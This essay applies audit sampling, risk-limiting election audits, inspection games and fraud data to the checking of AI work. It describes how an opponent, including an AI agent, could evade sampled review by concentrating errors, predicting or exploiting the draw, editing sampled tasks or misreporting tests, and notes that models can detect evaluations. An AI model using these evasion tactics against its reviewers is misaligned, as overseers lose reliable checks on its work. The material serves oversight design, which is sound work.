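If all items count equally, someone who knows how an auditor will draw her sample, but not which items she will draw, gains nothing by choosing where to put his errors. He can still gain by making fewer, larger errors. To counter this, the auditor can select each item with a probability proportional to the most harm an error in it could do. This works only if she knows that maximum, which she usually does for invoices and votes but often doesn't for AI work.

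### Why a good hiding place doesn't help

Suppose an employee wants to slip 50 false invoices into a batch of 1,000, and the auditor will check 57. If she always checks the largest or the most recent, he can put the false ones elsewhere. If she draws at random after he has finished, she misses all 50 just under 5% of the time, wherever he puts them. This is also why clustered errors were harmless, and it holds whether the errors are accidental or deliberate.

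He can improve his odds by using fewer false invoices. If he uses ten instead of 50, the auditor misses all of them about 55% of the time. He gets only a fifth of the money if every invoice is worth the same, but he can still get the full amount if he can make each false invoice five times as large.

### Fewer and larger errors

The table shows the effect in the €100 million ledger of 20,000 invoices, where the auditor tolerates a misstatement of €3 million. In each row, the employee adds €3 million of fictitious invoices. The auditor makes 100 separate draws, either from the invoices, each equally likely to be picked, or from the individual euros in the ledger.

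| False invoices | Value of each | Chance of catching one by drawing invoices | Chance of catching one by drawing euros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | €3,000 | 99% | 95% |
| 100 | €30,000 | 39% | 95% |
| 10 | €300,000 | 5% | 95% |
| 1 | €3 million | 0.5% | 95% |

The last column doesn't change because a random euro is false with probability *M*/*V*, where *M* is the total false amount and *V* the value of the ledger. The number of invoices that share *M* makes no difference. All *n* draws miss with probability (1 − *M*/*V*)ⁿ, so the auditor catches at least one false invoice with probability

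1 − (1 − *M*/*V*)ⁿ

With *M*/*V* at 3% and 100 draws, the chance of drawing at least one fake invoice is 95%. The employee can't lower this chance by inflating genuine invoices instead, because hiding €3 million of error would take invoices totalling more than €3 million, and the auditor would be more likely to draw one of them.

The formula assumes that each euro is drawn separately, but auditors who draw at a fixed interval don't do this. If the employee knows the interval, here €1 million, and controls the order of the ledger, he can put €30,000 of false invoices at the same point in each of the 100 intervals. The auditor's starting point then leads her to all of them or none, and she catches him only 3% of the time, as if she had drawn a single euro. She can prevent this by shuffling the ledger first or drawing each euro separately.

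Election auditors have the same problem with precincts, whose sizes can differ by a factor of ten or more. Aslam and colleagues' formula for a fixed number of bad precincts treats all precincts alike. In a later paper, *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, they assume an opponent who knows each precinct's chance of selection, and they call large precincts "juicier targets". They propose making each precinct's chance of selection proportional to its error bound, the most that miscounting there could have added to the winner's lead. With data from Ohio and Minnesota, this could cut the number of votes to count by a factor of two or three, compared with giving every precinct the same chance.

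They also describe a method in which the auditor decides separately whether to audit each precinct, and the chance of leaving a precinct out falls exponentially with its error bound. Leaving out two precincts with bounds of 200 votes each is as likely as leaving out one with a bound of 400, so the opponent again gains nothing by splitting or combining his errors.

### The limit on each item has to be right

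An opponent who wants to do a total harm of *M* must place errors in items whose limits add up to at least *M*, because no item can hold more harm than its limit. If the limits of all items add up to *E*, each draw therefore has a probability of at least *M*/*E* of hitting one of those items. If an item's limit is set too low, this minimum is no longer guaranteed, and that item becomes the best place to hide an error.

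An invoice's recorded value reliably limits how much it can be overstated. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009) point out in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* that financial auditors commonly use this value as the error bound. In elections, the reported totals can be used to calculate a bound. Suppose a precinct with 1,000 voters reported 600 votes for the winner and 400 for the loser. At worst, all 1,000 voted for the loser, so the winner was 1,000 votes behind instead of 200 ahead, and the reported lead was wrong by 1,200 votes.

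Aslam and colleagues assume that at most 20% of a precinct's votes are switched. Each switched vote changes the lead by two, so the error in this precinct is at most 400 votes. If the winner leads by 10,000 votes out of a million, auditors need 119 draws for 95% confidence with this tighter limit and 302 without it.

Dopp (2009), in *Checking election outcome accuracy*, argues that auditors who assume people would notice a miscount larger than 20% must let candidates pick suspicious-looking precincts for an extra check. Otherwise nobody would act on the suspicion, and an opponent could safely exceed 20%.

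AI work often has no such limit. Suppose an AI system made 10,000 changes to a company's software, a million lines in all, and a reviewer draws 300 lines at random and checks the changes that contain them. This method favors longer changes, so a five-line change that switches off the password check has only about a 0.15% chance of being selected. If the reviewer had instead drawn 300 changes with equal chances, it would have had a 3% chance, 20 times higher.

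The company could create a limit by restricting what each task can do. If an AI agent can pay out at most €500 per task, the loss from a wrong payment is at most €500, whatever the agent intended. The reviewer has to check every task that has no credible limit, as auditors do with very large invoices. Her work then grows in proportion to the number of such tasks.

### What else an opponent can attack

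Even with correct limits, an opponent can defeat the sample by changing the work after the draw, predicting the draw, altering the evidence or making errors that the reviewer doesn't recognise.

The work has to be final before anyone knows the sample. Hall and colleagues require officials to publish the vote total for each batch of ballots before they select batches for counting. In a "quick count", by contrast, observers monitor a random set of polling places on election day. *Conservative statistical post-election audits*, by the statistician Philip Stark, points out that poll workers can learn which places were chosen before the results are official, and cheat elsewhere. Similarly, if an AI agent learned which 59 of its tasks a reviewer would read while it could still edit them, it could correct those 59 and leave its errors in the rest. A company can prevent this by storing a copy of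 the work that the agent can't reach, and only then drawing the sample.

The opponent may know the sampling method, but he mustn't be able to predict which items will be drawn. Any item that the auditor is certain to leave out is a safe place for an error. If she never visits the most remote branch, or skips invoices under €50 because they seem unimportant, her sample supports no conclusion about them. Dopp notes that some people who campaign for election audits prefer to draw the sample with ten-sided dice, which any observer can understand, while others prefer computer-generated numbers, which are faster and may be easier to verify. For AI work, the system under review shouldn't have access to the program that draws the sample.

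The evidence must also be something the opponent can't alter. Hall and colleagues say auditors must count the same ballots that voters had the chance to verify. New Jersey passed an audit law with ambitious confidence levels, but in 2009 its voting machines produced no paper record, so auditors had nothing to compare the electronic totals with. A reviewer who relies on an AI agent's own account of which tests it ran is in a similar position. She needs a record made by something the agent can't change, or she has to rerun the tests.

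Finally, the reviewer has to recognise the error when she sees it. Accidental errors vary in how easy they are to spot, so an average detection rate is a reasonable guide to how many she will miss. But an opponent picks the errors she is worst at finding. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment recognised 45% of silent defects overall but fixed only 8% in the hardest task. If a reviewer could recognise no more than 8% of one kind of defect, an opponent who always used that kind would raise the clean sample she needs at a 5% tolerable rate from 132 items to 748. Wen and colleagues found that training a model for human approval can have a similar effect without anyone intending it.

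### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the cause

Election researchers have built these conditions into a procedure called a risk-limiting audit. If the accepted risk is 5%, at least 95% of wrong results would go to a full hand count, which corrects them. This guarantee holds whether the cause was a poll worker's mistake, a software bug or fraud.

Stark's procedure starts from the hypothesis that the reported winner lost, and the auditors then try to reject it:

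1. They draw a random sample of precincts and count the ballots by hand.
2. They measure how much the errors they found could have inflated the winner's lead.
3. They consider every way of distributing errors over the precincts that would make the reported result wrong. For the arrangement that is hardest to detect, they calculate the chance of finding so little error.
4. If this chance is small enough, they confirm the result. Otherwise they draw more precincts and repeat the calculation, until they have either confirmed the result or counted everything.

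Because of the third step, the auditors don't have to guess what an opponent would do, since his best arrangement of errors is among those they consider. They also don't need to know how he cheated. A reported result of 1,000 votes to 500 could really be a tie if someone switched 250 votes, officials overlooked 500 ballots for the loser, or a machine counted 500 blank votes for the winner. The auditors measure all of these errors by their effect on the lead.

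The fourth step avoids the problem with extending the sample of 59 invoices after an error, because Stark's auditors plan the stages in advance and set a stricter standard at each. This keeps the overall risk at or below 5%.

Earlier methods only gave the number of precincts auditors needed to check to find at least one error if the result was wrong. Hall and colleagues explain that this isn't enough for hand-marked ballots, because people and machines will read a few marks differently. Almost any large sample therefore contains discrepancies, and auditors need a rule for what to do next. Hall and colleagues tested such rules in four California elections in 2008. They found the methods too complex for routine use on a large scale, partly because the election software made it hard to export the data.

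Auditing a fixed percentage of precincts does not guarantee a high chance of detecting enough miscounting to change the winner. Dopp calculated that a 3% audit of 500 precincts would almost certainly detect it if the lead was wide, but in some close contests the chance was below 10%.

A risk-limiting audit saves work only when the reported result is right. If the result is wrong, the auditors will probably have to count every ballot, so the work grows in proportion to the number of ballots. The equivalent for AI work would be to check every task whenever the sample fails to show that the error is within the limit. A company that can't afford to do this could still reject the whole batch but couldn't promise to correct it.

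The guarantee also covers a single question with a clear answer, who won, and relies on a hand count that the law treats as the truth. Most AI work has no equivalent, because two experts may disagree about whether a legal memo or a software design is wrong.

### When the inspected party responds to the plan

A sample that would probably expose an opponent may also deter him. Game theorists study this with inspection games, which grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is keeping to an agreement. *Inspection Games* (2002), a handbook chapter by Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, surveys the field. One application is nuclear safeguards, where a plant operator reports how much nuclear material it holds and inspectors remeasure part of it to see whether any is missing. An ordinary statistical test assumes that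 the data don't depend on the test, but the operator can study the inspectors' methods before choosing what to falsify.

In the simplest game, the inspectee gains *G* from an undetected violation and loses *B* if the inspector catches him. If the chance of detection is *c*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

*c* > *G* / (*G* + *B*)

If the penalty is nine times the gain, a detection chance just above 10% is enough to deter someone from placing errors deliberately. An inspector therefore needs a much smaller sample to deter him than to be confident of catching him.

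The inspector does better if she announces her plan and commits to it. If she instead decides each time whether an inspection is worth the effort, she will want to skip it when she expects honesty, and then the inspectee will want to cheat. The result is that she inspects sometimes and he cheats sometimes. If she commits in advance to inspecting slightly more often than that, he does best by complying. So as long as the draw stays unpredictable, she doesn't need to keep her method secret, and secrecy can even put her at a disadvantage.

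Suppose the thief in the ledger example can choose how much to steal, and the auditor checks 100 euros drawn at random from the ledger's 100 million. If the only penalty for being caught is returning the money, he does best by stealing about €990,000. He then gets away with it 37% of the time, for an average gain of €366,000.

Suppose he also pays a penalty if he is caught. Each false euro adds roughly a one-in-a-million chance that the auditor will catch him, so a penalty of €1 million cancels the gain from that euro. With that penalty, stealing any amount loses him money on average. The penalty that deters him equals the sampling interval, which is the value of the ledger divided by the number of draws.

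If the ledger grows to €1 billion and the auditor still makes 100 draws, the interval becomes €10 million, and a penalty of €1 million no longer deters him. She would need 1,000 draws to restore deterrence. A sample of constant size can keep detecting a misstatement of 3%, but if the penalty is fixed, the sample needed for deterrence grows in proportion to the ledger, with an exponent of 1.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every false invoice and that the thief cares only about his average gain. For AI systems the second assumption is especially doubtful. A company can withdraw or retrain a model that it catches cheating, but nobody can say how much, if at all, that prospect affects the model's choices. The chance of detection doesn't depend on that effect.

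### What happens with real fraud

Outside auditors rarely discover fraud first. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about cases in which people defrauded their own employers. The latest edition, *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. External audits were the first to detect the fraud in 2% of cases, although 83% of the victims had their financial statements audited. Tips, more than half of them from employees, exposed 43% of cases, and internal audits exposed 15%.

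In *Fighting Fraud* (2024), McGowan of the Center for Audit Quality and McNeal of the ACFE argue that it would be a bad sign if external auditors found a much larger share of frauds than the 3% in the previous edition. They say the external audit is often the last check, so auditors should find only what managers, internal auditors and colleagues have missed.

This explains frauds that were discovered within months, but 44% of the cases in the 2026 report lasted longer than a year. Since 83% of victims had external audits, at least about a quarter of all cases must have lasted that long at a company with external audits. If those companies had yearly audits throughout, each of these frauds continued past at least one.

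Most of these frauds were too small for the auditors' samples to catch reliably, so the 2% still isn't evidence that random selection fails. In the most common category, theft or misuse of an employer's property, the median loss was $100,000. If someone hides that amount as false invoices in a $100 million ledger, an auditor who samples 100 of the ledger's dollars at random has a 9.5% chance of picking one from a false invoice. She designed her sample to find errors totaling $3 million. The frauds that external auditors found first had a median loss above $300,000, compared with less than $150,000 for those exposed by tips.

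Some of the stolen money was never in the sampling frame. In 9% of cases, for example, employees took cash before anyone had recorded it.

Concealment probably matters more when the fraud is large. The perpetrators created false paper documents in 39% of cases and altered genuine ones in 33%. Only 11% made no attempt to hide what they had done. If an auditor's sample includes a fictitious invoice backed by a convincing forged contract, she will count the invoice as correct, so the check fails even though the sampling worked. Asking people questions as well as reading documents may help. In the 2024 survey, when external auditors had discovered the fraud, 33% of respondents credited questions about fraud and 58% credited standard audit procedures.

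The survey can't give a detection rate because it includes only frauds that somebody discovered and a member chose to report. It also records only who found each fraud first, so it doesn't show how many the auditors would have found if nobody else had been looking.

Fraud victims that used surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000, compared with $149,000 for the others, and caught the fraud in eight months instead of 16. That fits the idea that unpredictable checks are harder to evade, but companies with surprise audits may also be better run in other ways.

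### Models that notice tests

AI models can notice that people are evaluating them, as the UK AI Security Institute describes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). A model that noticed could behave better in tests than in ordinary work, like an employee who knows when the auditors are coming.

The size of this effect is unclear. Anthropic had a judge model rate records of its behavioural tests, using readings of the tested model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the forum contributor cheema, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice in 43% of the records, and Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. But cheema complains that Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

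A larger test wouldn't solve the problem, because test questions aren't a random sample of real work. If a model made errors in 10% of its real tasks but none in tests, even 3,000 test questions wouldn't expose those errors. A random sample of 59 finished real tasks would contain at least one error 99.8% of the time. The model can't behave well only on the sampled tasks, because the sample is drawn after the work is done. The reviewer still has to recognise the errors, and the work may have caused harm by then.

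## Can automatic checks of every item shrink the human sample?

Automatic checks can greatly shrink the human sample when the reviewer is estimating an average, such as the share of AI-completed tasks that are wrong. A program scores every task, people check a random few, and the reviewer uses their verdicts to correct the program's bias. If the scores and verdicts have a correlation of 0.9, she needs 19% as many human checks as she would without the scores. The scores help much less when she wants to show that errors are very rare, and they don't help at all with errors that both the program and the people miss.

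### Correcting the machine with a random sample

Suppose an AI system has completed 100,000 tasks and a checking program flags 8% of them as wrong. A reviewer can't report 8% as the error rate, because she doesn't know how often the program is mistaken. She draws 1,000 tasks at random, and experts find that 5% are wrong. The program flagged 7.5% of the same 1,000 tasks, 2.5 points more than the experts found wrong. She subtracts 2.5 from 8 and estimates that 5.5% of all tasks are wrong. This is higher than the experts' 5% because her sample had a slightly smaller share of flagged tasks than the full set, so it probably had a slightly smaller share of wrong ones too.

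The estimate stays valid even if the program is badly biased. The reviewer knows the program's average score for all the tasks exactly. She uses the sample only to estimate the average gap between the scores and the experts' verdicts, and a random sample gets that gap right on average, however large it is. The sample does have to be random, because if experts checked only flagged tasks, she would learn nothing about the errors the program missed.

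In general, the calculation is

estimate = average verdict in the sample − β × (average score in the sample − average score of all tasks)

where β sets how much weight the scores get. In the example it was 1. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − *r*² of what it would be without the scores, where *r* is the correlation between scores and verdicts. The number of human checks she needs for a given precision falls by the same factor. The table starts from the roughly 1,800 checks it takes to estimate an error rate of about 5% to within one percentage point.

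| Correlation between scores and verdicts | Human checks needed | Share of the original number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,825 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1,369 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 931 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 347 | 19% |
| 0.95 | 178 | 10% |

A correlation of 0.9 is hard to reach. If 5% of tasks are wrong, a program that catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct tasks has a correlation of only 0.85. If it wrongly flags 5%, the correlation is 0.64, and the reviewer still needs 59% of the original checks. She also has to choose β well. The best β for this second program is about 0.5, and with β at 1 her estimate would be slightly less precise than if she had ignored the program.

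The size of the human sample doesn't depend on the number of tasks, so human checking has a growth exponent of 0, while the computing cost has an exponent of 1 if the program scores every task. At €50 for a human check and €0.05 for a score, cutting the human checks from 1,825 to 347 saves about €74,000. Scoring every task costs more than that above about 1.5 million tasks. To estimate an average, though, she could score a random 100,000 out of ten million tasks and get almost the same precision.

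The table also relies on the normal curve, which was inaccurate for ledgers with few errors and is inaccurate here too, because a good program rarely disagrees with the experts. At a correlation of 0.9, the 347 checks would contain only about three disagreements. At 0.95, the 178 checks would contain none about 40% of the time, and the usual formula would then give a margin of error close to zero.

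### An audit that stops when it knows enough

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for auditing company accounts that does not rely on the normal curve. In its setup, an auditor has an AI system that predicts how much of each transaction is misstated. The system learned from other companies' data, so nobody knows how accurate it will be on this company's. The auditor wants a range, say at most five percentage points wide, that contains the true misstated share of the money with 95% probability.

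1. She draws a transaction at random, with a chance proportional to its recorded value, and checks it by hand.
2. For every possible level of misstatement, a computer runs an imaginary gambler who starts with €1 and bets that this level is wrong.
3. If the level is in fact right, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching €20. The auditor therefore rules out every level whose gambler has reached €20.
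4. If the levels that remain span five points or less, she stops. Otherwise she draws another transaction.

She can look at the result after every check without weakening the guarantee, because the 5% covers the whole sequence of bets. An auditor who extends a sample of 59 after finding an error does weaken the guarantee.

After each draw, the computer compares the AI system's score for the transaction with the average score it expected, and adjusts the bet by a multiple of the difference. It learns that multiple from the earlier draws, so the multiple moves towards zero if the scores turn out to be useless. Shekhar and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds for any scores.

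In one simulated ledger with 200 transactions, 40 of them large, scores that closely tracked the true misstatement clearly reduced the number of checks, while poor scores made little difference. If the auditor knows in advance that every score is within, for example, 10% of the truth, she can reduce the checks further by also drawing transactions with high scores more often. Without that knowledge, drawing them more often can leave her with a very wide range.

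This rigour can require a larger sample. In another simulation, an auditor who gave every transaction the same chance of selection and used only the betting method had to check the entire ledger before the range was narrow enough. Drawing transactions in proportion to their value narrowed the range much sooner. Shekhar and colleagues, whose research the accounting firm PwC helped to fund, don't report results from a real audit, so how many hours their method would save in practice is unknown.

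### The same correction for AI output

Statisticians developed the same idea for other uses. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces it to prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023 to combine a small set of human labels with predictions for a much larger set. Their follow-up, PPI++, tunes the weight of the predictions, as β does above. Egami and colleagues' design-based supervised learning, also from 2023, does something similar for social scientists who use language models to label documents. This method requires them to know each document's chance of getting an expert label.

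Many researchers now apply this to tests of AI systems, where a language model often judges another model's answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that there are too few human labels for a precise estimate, while the model's verdicts are plentiful but biased, partly because language models tend to give similar judgements and avoid the extremes of a scale.

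An older approach works with the judge's error rates instead of its average bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* calls this a classical measurement-error problem, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) belongs to this line of work. If a judge flags 8% of answers, catches 90% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones, the true error rate is

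(8% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 7.9%

The result is very sensitive to how often the judge wrongly flags correct answers. If that rate is 5% instead of 1%, the same 8% implies a true error rate of only 3.5%. A company that measured the judge's rates on last year's model could therefore badly misjudge this year's error rate. A fresh random sample of the work being checked avoids this problem.

Most methods based on prediction-powered inference assume that people's earlier answers don't affect which items they judge next. A reviewer breaks this assumption if she finds errors in tax questions and then checks more tax questions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* lists recent extensions that allow for such choices and adds one for ranking chatbots when earlier votes determine which pair people compare next.

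### What a screen leaves behind

A company will usually want to correct the errors as well as count them. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 tasks are wrong, and a program catches 98% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the correct ones. People then review the 2,940 flagged tasks and fix the errors. Of the 97,060 unflagged tasks, 40 are still wrong, or 0.04%.

The screen reduces the sample needed to show that errors are below a loose limit. Before the screen, an auditor who expects 2% of the tasks to be wrong needs a sample of 181 to test them against a limit of 5%. Afterwards, she needs a sample of 59 and has about a 98% chance of finding no errors in it. However, people must also review the flagged tasks, and the number of flagged tasks grows in proportion to the total number of tasks.

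To claim that the error rate in the remainder is below 0.1%, she still needs about 3,000 human checks that find no errors. The program gave every remaining task the same verdict, so she can't use its verdicts to tell which ones are wrong. With 40 errors left, a sample of 3,000 would contain at least one about 70% of the time, and the remainder would then fail the test even though its error rate is below the limit. Allowing one error in the sample raises the number of checks to about 4,700.

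Correcting the program's average doesn't solve this problem either. At an error rate of 5%, a program that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct tasks cut the human checks to about 27% of the original number. At an error rate of 0.1%, the same program raises 11 false alarms for every real error it flags. The correlation falls to 0.27, and she needs 93% of the original checks.

She might try multiplying two rates, as auditors do with the audit risk model. If 2% of the tasks were wrong before the screen, and the screen misses at most 5% of errors, then at most 0.1% of tasks are errors that got through. To show that the screen misses at most 5%, she has to test it on 59 errors, and it has to catch them all. These must be a random sample of the system's real errors, so with 2% of tasks wrong, she has to check about 2,950 random tasks to find 59. Planting errors would take less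 time, but planted errors may be easier for the screen to catch than real ones.

### Does scanning the whole ledger replace sampling?

Some accountants think auditors no longer need samples. Adewole (2026), in *Testing Every Transaction Changes the Audit*, says auditors sampled because their hours were limited, not because they considered it ideal. Accountancy Age's *The end of sampling* (2025) compares relying on a sample to "looking through a keyhole when the whole door is open". Software can check every invoice in a ledger for correct tax treatment, approval limits and consistency with other accounts, which removes the sampling risk for those checks.

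Accountancy Age describes a British manufacturer whose auditors used to sample only capital purchases above a certain value. When they analysed the whole register, they found that a wrong software setting had caused many cheaper items to be recorded as assets instead of expenses. The full scan helped, but the case is weak evidence against random sampling. The old method excluded purchases below the threshold, so it couldn't have found the error however many items the auditors checked. A random sample of the whole register might also have found it, if the error was common enough.

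A scan finds only the kinds of error it was designed to detect. It can match every invoice to an approval without showing that the goods arrived or that the approver was honest. If an error affects 5% of items and the scan has no rule for it, scanning a million items will find no cases, while a random sample of 59 items checked by a human has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reviewer still has to recognise the error, but she can notice kinds of error that the scan has no rule for.

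Research by the PCAOB, the US audit oversight board, found that auditors sometimes analyse every transaction in an account, mainly to identify risks but increasingly to test the items themselves. Several people who commented on the draft of its *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) asked whether a scan of the whole population that flags nothing is enough evidence. The board declined to say that it is. For example, an auditor who matches all the quantities a company invoiced to the quantities it shipped may still need to examine a sample of purchase orders and cash receipts that came from outside the company.

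Companies often give auditors electronic information from outside sources, and could change it first. The PCAOB's rules therefore also require the auditor to find out where the information came from and test how the company handled it. The rules apply to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, so for most companies they first cover the 2026 audit.

Scans can also create a lot of work. PCAOB notes that a scan may flag dozens or even hundreds of items, and it requires the auditor to determine whether they indicate misstatements or weak controls. She can sometimes handle them as a group, for example if many customers' payments differ from their invoices only because exchange rates moved. IAASB (2023) says it may also be appropriate to test a sample of the flagged items, if that gives a reasonable basis for a conclusion about all of them. Suppose a scan flags 10,000 of a million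 invoices and the auditor finds that 59 chosen at random are all harmless. She can conclude that at most about 500 of the 10,000 are real errors, or 0.05% of all invoices. This bound doesn't cover errors among the 990,000 invoices the scan didn't flag.

Sampling the flagged items keeps the auditor's own work from growing with the size of the ledger, but preparing the data for a scan can take a lot of time. According to Accountancy Age, getting clean and complete data out of clients' systems often takes 30% to 40% of the initial audit time.

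Standard-setters don't regard checking every item as proof. ISCA, Singapore's accountancy body, says that testing 100% of a population still gives an auditor only reasonable assurance, the same standard as in any other audit. The IAASB's *Catalog of Issues and Possible Actions* (2025) similarly says that technology doesn't change the aim of an audit, but adds that it may lead people to expect more from auditors.

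### Regulators on AI as the checker

Language models can check things that simple rules can't, such as whether a contract contains a lease. In March 2026 Britain's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on generative and agentic AI, which *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (FRC, 2026) describes as the first from any audit regulator. The guidance warns that an AI tool may cover an entire population but give less conclusive evidence about each item than a traditional check would. It may be impossible to compare the two kinds of evidence numerically, so auditors have to use their judgement.

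The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) lets firms accept a higher risk of faulty output from a tool if the audit as a whole becomes more likely to catch a material misstatement, so the tool doesn't have to match the older procedure item by item. That is reasonable, but a firm needs to know how often the tool is wrong to make this trade-off, and the most direct way to find out is to have people check a random sample of its output.

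The American rules are less specific. The PCAOB's 2024 amendments don't cover AI, and CalCPA, the California accountants' society, says that older standards still largely govern it. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that auditors, lawmakers and investors have urged the PCAOB to give AI priority.

The FRC suggests having one model review another's work, because different models may have different abilities and biases. How much this helps depends on how different their mistakes are.

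### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, measured how often two models choose the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. This avoids counting two models as alike just because both are usually right. The researchers found substantial agreement, especially between accurate models and between models with the same developer or underlying architecture. They note that accurate models may prefer the same wrong answers because some are closer to the right one.

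In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues used a different measure, which also corrects for accuracy, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They considered whether hard questions could explain the trend, but similarity rose only slightly with difficulty. They worry that people will rely more on AI checkers as models' errors get harder to spot, while the checkers come to share those errors.

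The pattern holds for much newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had language models pick the better of two answers and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

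The extra judges therefore add little. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect shows that these three are worth about 1.4 independent ones. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth no more than 1.8. Hossain and colleagues also made ten judges by prompting each of five small open-weight models in two ways. These judges' errors were less correlated (0.21), so the ten were worth 3.5 independent judges, but they were much less accurate.

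Using leading models from different companies didn't make their errors less correlated. The average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three of Google's Gemini models. This differs from Kim and colleagues' finding about shared developers, perhaps because the newer models are all more accurate. The correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. But greater independence among the judges didn't always improve their verdicts. A majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of 11.

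In forecasting, the overlap was even greater. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough. GPT-4o is also an old model.

### What an AI checker is worth

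Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions and a second model checks it by answering the same questions. Each is wrong 8% of the time, and people settle every disagreement correctly. The only errors left are on questions that both models got wrong. The table shows how many errors would remain in 100,000 questions at the correlations above.

| Correlation between the two models' errors | Share of the first model's errors that the check catches | Errors left |
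| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 92% | 640 |
| 0.21 | 73% | about 2,200 |
| 0.56 | 40% | about 4,800 |
| 0.77 | 21% | about 6,300 |

The second model is equally accurate in every row, so a company can't tell from accuracy alone which row it is in. The table is also only a rough guide to other kinds of work, because Hossain and colleagues measured errors between judges, not between a writer and a checker. A model that looks for faults in a finished program may catch errors it would have made itself.

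Having a human check a random sample would reveal the problem. With a correlation of 0.56, the two models agree on about 94% of the questions, and about 5% of those shared answers are wrong. If the reviewer draws 59 shared answers at random, she has a 95% chance of including at least one error. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure judges' accuracy and find the mistakes the judges share.

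Human reviewers can make those mistakes too. Suppose 5% of tasks are wrong and the reviewers recognise only half of these errors. If the program catches exactly the same half, its scores match their verdicts perfectly, and by the formula she needs hardly any human checks. Her estimate will then be 2.5%, half the true rate, and nothing in the results will reveal the error. A high correlation can therefore mean either that the program is accurate or that it misses the same errors as the people checking it.

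This is more likely if reviewers see the program's verdict before they decide. FRC warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and suggests that reviewers may need to form their own view before comparing it with the machine's. For the random sample, that means hiding the scores until the experts have recorded their verdicts.
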